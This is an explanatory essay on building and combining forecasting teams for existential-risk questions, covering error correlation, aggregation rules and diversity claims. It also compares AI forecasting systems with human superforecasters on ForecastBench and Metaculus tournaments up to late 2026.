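An organisation that can't tell which good forecasters are right about extinction can combine their forecasts. It must then decide whether to give a place on the team to the most accurate person available or to a less accurate person who sees the problem differently. A less accurate forecaster can improve the team on ordinary questions if her errors differ enough from everyone else's, but nobody can measure whether they do on extinction questions.

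### What averaging gains from disagreement

When a team averages its forecasts, an exact identity links the team's error to its members' errors:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

Suppose three people give an event chances of 2%, 10% and 30%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.9604, 0.81 and 0.49, which average 0.7535. Their mean forecast is 14%, and the variance around it is 0.0139. The identity gives 0.7535 − 0.0139 = 0.7396, the squared error of a 14% forecast.

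Because a variance can't be negative, a team's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. Many people expect no gain from averaging. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about five people whose forecasts of attendance at film screenings typically miss by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Sixty-seven thought the average of the five forecasts would miss by 30. That is the worst case, which happens only if all five always err in the same direction.

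The identity does not justify recruiting people only because they disagree, since a wild forecast usually raises the average squared error as well as the variance. Suppose the event does not happen, and a forecast of 60% replaces the 30%. The variance rises from 0.0139 to 0.0659, but the average squared error rises by more, from 0.0335 to 0.1235. The team's squared error therefore almost triples, from 0.0196 to 0.0576.

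### Errors that people share

The identity applies once the outcome is known. To choose a team in advance, an organiser needs to know how the members' errors tend to move together. Suppose that each of n forecasters makes errors that average zero and have variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

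σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The table applies this formula to two invented teams. The experts have σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.7. The varied forecasters are individually worse, with σ² = 1.3, but their errors are less alike, with ρ = 0.3. Lower figures in the table are better.

| Team size | Experts | Varied forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
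| 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

An organisation should hire an expert if it can hire only one person, but the varied forecasters if it can hire ten. The varied group would keep its advantage until its members' individual error variance was almost double the experts'. Hiring more experts barely helps, because the error variance of their average cannot fall below ρσ², which is 0.7 here.

A fall in correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 is large, however. If varied recruitment lowered it only to 0.6, a team of ten would match the expert team's accuracy when its members' error variance was 14% higher than the experts'.

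The same arithmetic applies when an outsider whose error variance is twice an expert's replaces one of the ten experts. If her errors are unrelated to theirs, the team's error variance falls from 0.73 to 0.61. If the correlation is 0.3, it falls only to 0.69, and if the correlation is 0.5, it rises to 0.74. A less accurate outsider therefore improves the team only if her errors differ enough from the experts' errors.

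The formula also assumes that errors average to zero. If everyone tends to err in the same direction, averaging does not remove that bias, however large the team. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes a large live audience whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres, close to the true 324. The same audience's average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, far below the correct answer of 134. Stafford suspects that people relied on the famous emperors they could remember, a shortcut that leads nearly everyone to guess too low.

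### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a much stronger claim for varied teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They concluded that "diversity trumps ability", based partly on a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 in a circle. Each simulated problem solver, or agent, had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead and moved whenever it found a higher value. When it got stuck, the next agent continued from there, and the group stopped when no agent could find a higher value.

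With step sizes of up to 20, groups of the ten best agents reached an average value of 93.5, and groups of ten randomly chosen agents reached 96.1. Hong and Page argue that the best agents did worse because they were similar to one another and so got stuck in the same places.

They also proved that, under three assumptions, a large enough random group beats an equally large group of the best agents from a sufficiently large pool. The assumptions are that no agent always finds the highest point, that some agent can always improve on a point where another is stuck, and that one agent is better than all the rest.

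In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it omits the assumption that all the values are different, and trivial once corrected. She illustrates the corrected version with six agents and a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every agent at least once, and the six together always find the highest point. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and only the 50 best agents are kept, all 50 will be copies of the single best agent and will do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every agent with one agent working alone, so it doesn't help in deciding whom to hire.

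Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but rejected Hong and Page's explanation. Groups she built to have the highest possible score on their measure of diversity did worse than the median random group. This is a good objection to the measure, but a weaker one to the idea that diversity explains the result. The measure compares step sizes position by position, so it treats an agent with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both get stuck at the same points. Counting the different step sizes in a group works better. In the two example groups that Thompson prints, the ten best agents use 10 different step sizes, while the ten random agents use 19 of the possible 20. The random group has more ways to escape from a point, so variety probably does explain its success.

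The simulation is still a poor guide to choosing forecasters. Its agents hardly differed in ability. In one typical run, with step sizes of up to 12, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3, so a random group gave up almost no skill. Bad suggestions also did the group no harm, because an agent could see at once whether a new point was higher. A forecasting team can't tell which member's probability is better, so a bad forecast pulls the average towards it.

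In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that people with diverse tools can outperform high-ability groups at prediction too. When forecasts are averaged, whether they do depends on how accurate the people are and how similar their errors are. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

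### Small groups of good forecasters

Studies of real forecasts support the compromise of picking several people with good records and averaging their forecasts. Mannes and colleagues tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates by nearly 1,400 people, and on about 28,000 professional forecasts of six US economic indicators. The table shows each method's typical error as a fraction of the average individual's error.

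| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Person with the best record so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of a small top-ranked group (2 to 10 people) | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The small groups clearly beat the single best person. Their lead over the whole crowd was small enough to be due to chance, although for the economists it became statistically significant when the researchers ranked them using only their latest forecasts.

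Relying on one top forecaster is risky because a good record is partly luck. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed for the second half of 2005. For the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

The best group size varies greatly from one task to another. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied an online game in which people manage imaginary football teams made up of real players. Each week a manager names one player as captain, and that player's points count double. They treated each choice as a vote and calculated how many points the most popular captains would have earned over a season. Copying a random manager would have earned 212 points on average, while the most popular choices among all 61,635 managers with past records would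 have earned about 280. Counting only the votes of managers whom a simple model had ranked highest beforehand would have earned more than 300, for any group of up to 10,000. Only 7% of the top 10,000 managers did that well on their own.

Goldstein and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which managers choose between two players. The best manager is right 80% of the time, and accuracy falls towards 50% further down the ranking. If the managers choose independently, a majority vote is most accurate with 61 of them. With thousands, it is less accurate than the best manager alone. An organiser should therefore stop adding people when their errors outweigh the knowledge they add. That point depends on how quickly skill falls off, which nobody knows for existential risk.

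### Rewarding people for what they add

Ranking forecasters by individual accuracy misses those who are useful because they differ from the rest. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make identical forecasts. The twentieth may have useful information the others lack, but a simple average gives her only 5% of the weight.

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose measuring each person's contribution to the crowd's accuracy. They score the crowd's average forecast with and without that person, then average the difference over all the questions the person answered. In the example of 2%, 10% and 30%, the crowd's squared error is 0.7396 if the event happens. Removing the 30% forecast would raise the error to 0.8836, so that person's contribution is positive. Removing the 2% forecast would lower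 it to 0.64, so that person's contribution is negative. People whose average contribution is positive receive weight in proportion to it, and everyone else receives none.

Budescu and Chen tested this method on volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events. They used a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 75:

| How the researchers combined the forecasts | Average score |
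|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, weighted equally | 86.46 |
| All 420 active forecasters, weighted equally | 83.73 |
| Top 220 forecasters, weighted by past score | 80.07 |
| All 420 active forecasters, weighted by past score | 77.35 |

Contribution weighting narrowed the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect score by about 28%. It beat the plain average on 71 of 90 new events, but did worse overall on the 16 economic events among them.

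Weighting by past score did worse than equal weighting, which is surprising because weighting by skill helped in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One likely reason is that volunteers chose their own events and Budescu and Chen used raw scores, which can reward people for choosing easy questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence for measuring contribution than against using track records.

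A second test, on professional forecasts of European inflation, shows that a forecaster can be inaccurate individually and still improve a team. Of 76 regular forecasters, 15 had average scores below what someone could get by giving every outcome the same probability, yet they improved the crowd's forecasts on average. A strict accuracy test would have excluded all 15. Accuracy still mattered, since many more forecasters were both inaccurate and unhelpful. An equally weighted average of the six best contributors scored 62.57, against 57.86 for the whole crowd, while groups of fewer than three did worse than the whole crowd.

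The same economists forecast growth poorly. Both the plain average of their forecasts (53.39) and the contribution-weighted average (54.48) scored below the 57.15 that equal probabilities would have earned. Better weights can't supply knowledge that the forecasters don't have, and forecasters may lack the knowledge needed for some existential-risk questions.

### Noise, bias and information

Whether a team needs more people or different people depends on the kind of mistakes its members make. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of accuracy and error. It explains them with a game in which people estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads, where the base rate is 25%.

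- *Information* moves a forecast towards the truth. Someone who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads.
- *Bias* moves forecasts consistently in one direction. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.
- *Noise* moves forecasts for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but at random.

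The full model uses a hidden variable, Z\*, that adds up every signal about an event. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster's own reading of those signals is Z. Bias is the difference between the averages of Z and Z\*, information is their covariance, and noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. Researchers can estimate all three from forecasts on many resolved questions.

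Satopää and colleagues applied the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before questions resolved. Members of superforecaster teams had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for trained members of ordinary teams. In the model, less noise accounted for an improvement equal to 16.9% of the ordinary teams' score, less bias for 10.0% and more information for 6.4%, so about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from making less erratic forecasts.

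Individual consistency matters less to an organisation that averages many forecasts, because averaging removes much of the noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A team of three therefore gains a lot from recruiting steady people, while a team of fifty can tolerate more erratic members but needs people who correct its shared biases or bring information it lacks.

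The superforecasters also shared a weakness that would be serious on existential-risk questions. About ten days before questions closed, their forecasts became more biased than those of ordinary teams toward predicting too little change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to win by moving small probabilities closer to zero. If a tournament rewards this habit, selecting its winners will fill a team with people who share it.

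### Variety of assumptions

Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity, such as differences in age, gender or ethnicity, from functional diversity, which is variety in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. Background may influence how people think, but Hong and Page's simulation varied only the method of search. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and trouble communicating. A demographically varied panel won't make varied errors if everyone on it learned about AI risk from the same few books, though there may be other good reasons to recruit people from many backgrounds.

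For existential risk, an organiser should look for differences in assumptions that could change the forecast, like those between the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project on AI risk. The organiser can ask applicants to write down their starting assumptions before they talk to one another, then group those who reason alike and choose the best forecasters from each group.

A team can gain different viewpoints without giving up much skill. Short-run rankings of proven forecasters are a poor guide to who is right about extinction, so an organiser loses little by choosing the tenth-best forecaster over the fifth-best if the tenth-best reasons differently. Replacing either of them with someone who has shown no skill is a much worse trade.

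### The shared error that nobody can see

An organiser can see that forecasters reason differently, but needs many questions with known answers to measure how their errors correlate.

Rewriting the correlated-error formula makes the difficulty clearer. The error variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

We can use the spread of the forecasts to estimate (1 − ρ)σ²/n, the part of the team's expected squared error that shrinks as the team grows. The spread doesn't help us estimate ρσ², the part that remains however many people join, because subtracting one person's forecast from another's cancels both the truth and any error they share.

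The ten experts from the earlier table, with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.7, would show an average spread of 0.3. Ten excellent forecasters with σ² = 0.3 and independent errors would show the same spread, but the error variance of their average would be 0.03, compared with 0.73 for the experts. Scoring the teams on resolved questions would soon reveal the difference in accuracy, but on extinction questions they would look equally reliable. AI systems trained on similar data present the same problem.

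Correlations from short-run questions can serve as a rough substitute. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress after 2022, which suggests that the two groups share some errors about AI. But such patterns may not carry over to another topic. When Budescu and Chen compared economists' forecasts of inflation and growth, 41% of the economists made a positive contribution on one but not on the other. Someone who improves a team's forecasts of AI test scores may therefore not improve its forecasts of human extinction.

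### Choosing how to combine the forecasts

The rule for combining forecasts can matter as much as who is on the team. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The simple average of the two is 1.69%.

An alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. We turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert the result into a probability. The odds are 0.00381 for the superforecasters and 0.03093 for the experts, their geometric mean is 0.01086, and the combined probability is 1.07%. A weighted average of the two probabilities would give the same figure if the superforecasters had 74% of the weight and the experts 26%.

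The median can be even more sensitive to who is on the team. If six people on a team of eleven say 0.38% and five say 3%, the median is 0.38%. Replacing one of the six with someone who says 3% raises the median to 3%.

Each rule suits a different view of the disagreement. Suppose a policymaker thinks one of the two camps has the right estimate, and that each is equally likely to have it. Her own estimate should then be the arithmetic mean, 1.69%. If she instead thinks both figures are imprecise estimates of the same risk, and that forecasters are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense.

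Geometric averaging generally gives lower results because it limits the influence of very high forecasts, as Budescu and Chen note. It also gives very low forecasts a lot of influence. If a third person puts the risk at one in a million, the simple average falls from 1.69% to 1.13%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 1.07% to about 0.05%. A single forecast of zero would make the combined forecast zero. An organiser who uses this rule should therefore set a minimum forecast in advance and choose the rule before seeing its result.

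### One mixed team or two panels

An organiser can put people with different views in one team, or keep them in separate panels and report both results. No study seems to have directly compared the two arrangements on existential-risk questions.

The best evidence for mixing viewpoints comes from short-run tournaments. Among trained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, those in teams had an average Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for those who worked alone, and Satopää and colleagues found that teams reduced bias as well as noise. A mixed team can correct factual mistakes and tell a superforecaster about research she has missed. But the project's teams were told to challenge one another, and they regularly learned who had been right as questions resolved.

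Without that feedback, discussion could make errors more alike without making them smaller. Budescu and Chen cite an experiment in which even mild social influence undermined the wisdom of crowds on simple estimation tasks. Satopää and colleagues suggest that team members avoid extreme forecasts partly because a bad one would lower their status. That caution is useful when extreme forecasts are mostly noise, but it could also keep the one person who has noticed a real danger from saying so. Mixing the two camps in the 2022 tournament did not lead them to agree either.

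Separate panels show a decision-maker whether the disagreement affects her decision. Suppose a safety programme is worth funding if the risk of extinction from AI is above 0.2%. Both medians are higher than that, so she can fund it without deciding which camp is right. If the threshold is 1.5%, the camps' medians fall on opposite sides of it, and a single combined figure would hide this. The same forecasts would lead her to fund the programme if she combined them with a simple average, but to reject it if she used the geometric mean of the odds.

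The panels can still learn from each other. Members can record private forecasts, exchange arguments and evidence with the other panel, and then forecast again. The organiser can publish each panel's estimates from before and after the exchange, a combined estimate, and the rule used to combine them. If the panels move closer together, readers can check whether new evidence persuaded members or they merely drifted towards the middle.

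## How accurate are AI forecasters compared with the best humans?

An organisation that combines forecasters could include AI systems among them. These are language models, usually with search tools and a set procedure, that output probabilities for future events. In mid-2025 the best humans were still clearly more accurate than the best AI forecasters. By the end of 2026, neither of the two main live comparisons showed a statistically significant gap between them, at least on questions that resolve fairly soon.

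### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have trained them on the answers. A new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates using public records such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict data. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an example from September 2025, which asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

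ForecastBench's human benchmark is still the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. AI systems answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. For a market question on the main leaderboard, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price implies 60%, a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, her adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means that she beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well AI models do on them.

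*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data and code, reports that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' average Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173.

Only resolved questions count, so the question about Mars has not yet affected anyone's score. The superforecasters' resolved questions cover at most two years. A new AI system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, so its first ranking depends on questions that resolved within about seven weeks.

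### From a human lead to likely parity

According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). That gap is about the same as the gap between a forecaster who is 14 percentage points off on every question and one who always gives the true probability. The Forecasting Research Institute projected that if AI kept improving at the same rate, it would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

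Superforecasters expected a slightly longer wait. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the full set of questions. The best of these, from Cassi AI, had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

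The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. All four values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A small human lead could also produce these values, so they don't prove equality, but a lead as large as the one in 2025 now looks unlikely.

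The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would make the comparison much more direct. No results from that round appear to be public as of early December.

Other researchers had claimed parity earlier, but they had tested AI systems on questions that had already resolved. Metaculus distrusts such tests because a search tool can return a page written after the event. In one such test of 177 questions, an AI system scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. However, the developers had applied a statistical correction to the AI system's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

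### Ten Pros against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the other main comparison, which doesn't depend on old human forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, developers enter AI forecasters, or "bots", in a tournament that repeats every four months. Metaculus also pays ten Pro forecasters, chosen for past accuracy and clear written reasoning, to answer some of the same questions.

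In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros had not answered and put the top ten in a team. This prevents bots from making the team through lucky guesses on the questions that decide the match. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

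The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. All the questions resolved between January and May, so the longest horizon was about four months.

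Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score, which for each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't, the relevant probabilities are 40% and 25%, and the bots score +47. Zero is a tie.

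In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' average score was −20.03, which converts to a probability ratio of e^(−0.2003), or about 0.82. The bots therefore typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. For example, if the Pros gave it 80%, the bots would have given it about 65%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Probability bots gave the true outcome, relative to the Pros |
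|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% less |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% less |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% less |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 | 0.3% less |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring figures, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer ones. The summer interval is an approximation based on Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935. The Pros were ahead in both seasons, but neither lead was statistically significant. The spring interval is consistent with bots giving the true outcome anywhere from about 5% less probability than the Pros to about 2% more. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

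Although the spring match was nearly a tie on average, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions. That doesn't prove they were more accurate, because the bots won by larger margins. But the near-tie depends partly on a few questions where the bots were far ahead, and another set of 99 questions might not include any like them.

### Individual Pros and bots

Individual Pros look stronger than the team result suggests. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together in spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In the summer, four Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

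This is partly because averaging helped the bots. By itself, the best spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Each Pro's forecast may already include some averaging, because the Pros could see what the others thought. These rankings are therefore weak evidence that a Pro working alone would beat the best bot. Metaculus also notes that Pros use language models, so FutureEval compares bots with people who use AI tools.

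Most of the top bots run one or more language models inside a scaffold, a program that directs the research, repeats the forecasts and combines them. Metaculus also ran its own bots with one standard prompt, and the best of these in spring came 18th. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. An organisation that types its question into a chatbot may therefore get a less accurate forecast than these results suggest.

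### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions for human forecasters, although they can't win prizes. In spring 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a "statistical dead heat", since luck plays a large part in any forecasting competition.

The bots did better in the summer, at least for most of the season. On 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares results like these to exhibition matches. De Neufville, who also works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are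 close. The next Metaculus Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet. Like FutureEval, each Cup covers only a few months.

A high rank in the Cup can be misleading because most entrants skip many questions. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own single-prompt bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. Only 54 people forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and among those 54 the bot also ranked 33rd, in the bottom half.

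Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The evidence supports "equal", but "beat" is harder to justify because the bots' leads on ForecastBench's market questions and in the summer Cup could easily be luck, and the Pros have finished ahead every time in FutureEval.

### Who profits from the answer

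Many of those arguing about whether AI has reached parity have a commercial interest in the answer. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses and has been the most prominent critic of the ForecastBench announcement. Cassi, Preseen and other AI forecasting companies benefit from the conclusion that AI has reached parity. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* uses ForecastBench results to promote the company's model, and FutureSearch lists its own agent first on a benchmark it built itself. Metaculus runs the bot tournaments but also offers its Pros' services to clients.

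This is a good reason to give more weight to live tests with published methods than to a company's account of its own performance, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with a "snapshot" of superforecasters from 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally revise their forecasts as news arrives and argue in teams, which improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

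This is a strong objection to treating ForecastBench as a contest between AI and superforecasters at their best. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts part of it, and warns that its statistical method for linking old and new questions becomes less reliable over time. Dominus checked one way the method might fail. Forecasters find it easier to beat the market on questions where the market is uncertain, so the mix of questions the superforecasters received might have helped or hurt their score. Correcting for this moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

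A separate problem affects anyone who reads the leaderboard over time. ForecastBench converts the adjusted scores into an index on which higher is better:

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the average difficulty of the market questions. C rose by about 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' index on market questions therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed. Someone who compared the two figures could wrongly conclude that the humans had become less accurate.

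FutureEval best addresses the objection about old forecasts, because its Pros can discuss the questions and answer them in the same week as the bots. In July 2026 Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh, and pointed out that the Pros had won every season by a large margin. That was true of the results then available, but the large margin was gone in the spring result, which Metaculus published in September. However, FutureEval doesn't require forecasters to update, so neither test measures how well people and AI systems follow a question for months.

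### Many entries, some of them lucky

If enough AI systems enter a test, a few will do well by chance. Superforecasters in the February survey made this point about ForecastBench, which keeps testing new systems against one human score.

Dominus tested whether 527 forecasters, including the superforecaster median, had beaten the market price. About 90 were not clearly worse than the market. Of these, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median appeared to beat it significantly, but about two would do so by luck alone if all 90 were exactly as good as the market. After a standard correction for running so many tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

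Dominus still takes the two results seriously because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis began. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for being at the top of the leaderboard.

Results on other questions are better evidence that Cassi's success is not just luck. A bot with the same name came sixth in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament and was fourth in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. It seems to be a very good forecaster, but all ten Pros finished above it in the combined spring ranking of Pros and bots.

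### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's market questions come with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only repeated the price in the prompt would score 70.9 on the August index, and one who only looked up the newer price on the due date would score 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying prices doesn't explain the top results. It could explain many of the others, since three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better than the price in the prompt.

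Simpler systems do much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while a forecaster who always says 50% would score 50. These models had no search tools, so the better systems would probably lose less without the price. The superforecasters had the price too, and some mentioned it when explaining their forecasts.

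Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market in that test, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 rate cut, which superforecasters gave a probability of 100% when the market gave it a probability in the low 90s.

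That example is weak evidence. If the market probability of a cut was 92%, the market's Brier score was only 0.0064 worse than the superforecasters', and without a cut the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score. The test covered decisions since November 2024, and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight a year, so it can't have included many more than a dozen decisions. The horizon was also short, since one of the AI forecasts that Good Judgment quotes was made a week before the meeting.

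FutureEval gives bots less opportunity to copy existing forecasts, because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from them and its standard prompt contains no market price, although a bot with a search tool may find one. An organisation concerned with extinction risk needs to know how an AI forecaster performs without a trustworthy price to start from, and ForecastBench's market questions can't be used to measure that.

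### One model against a human median

A reader of the institute's 2025 update objected that ForecastBench favours humans by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which benefits from averaging. A fairer test would compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

This was a good point about GPT-4.5 in 2025, but it applies less to the systems that have since caught up. Cassi's system, for example, combines forecasts from several models, and another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. In FutureEval's comparison, a team of ten bots and a team of ten people also performed almost equally well.

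### Questions with plenty of data

Critics say that the questions favour forecasters who can process a lot of data quickly. This is true of ForecastBench's dataset questions, which often require forecasters to look up a series of numbers and work out how much they usually change. By July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions, typically about ten days after the systems entered.

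The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of judgment because many are about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some of them are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach these two questions with sports or climate records.

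The spring FutureEval results fit this criticism. The bots beat the Pros on questions that asked for a number, with an average score of +3.47, but lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). But the samples were small (only nine questions were multiple-choice), and a year earlier the bots had lost heavily on all three types.

De Neufville argues that the distinction between data and judgment matters less than he used to think. People often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. On questions like that, better access to data is a real forecasting advantage rather than a flaw in the test.

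The advantage should shrink on questions about extinction, where the relevant records don't exist. None of these tests has scored a forecast made decades ahead.

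## Have hybrid teams outperformed human-only teams?

A hybrid team uses both human judgment and machine forecasts to reach its final probability. Hybrid teams have usually forecast better than people working without machines, but they have much less often beaten both the people alone and the machines alone. The second comparison matters more now that AI forecasters roughly match the best humans on short-run questions, because an organisation could use the AI alone. Most of the evidence comes from older machines and ordinary volunteers, and none comes from questions about catastrophe.

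### Three ways to combine people and machines

Hybrid teams differ in how the machine's forecast or knowledge reaches the final answer:

- *Assistance:* a person consults an AI system, then makes her own forecast.
- *Pooling:* people and machines forecast separately, and a formula combines the results.
- *Discussion support:* an AI system joins a human team's conversation, for example to supply facts, and the team makes the forecast.

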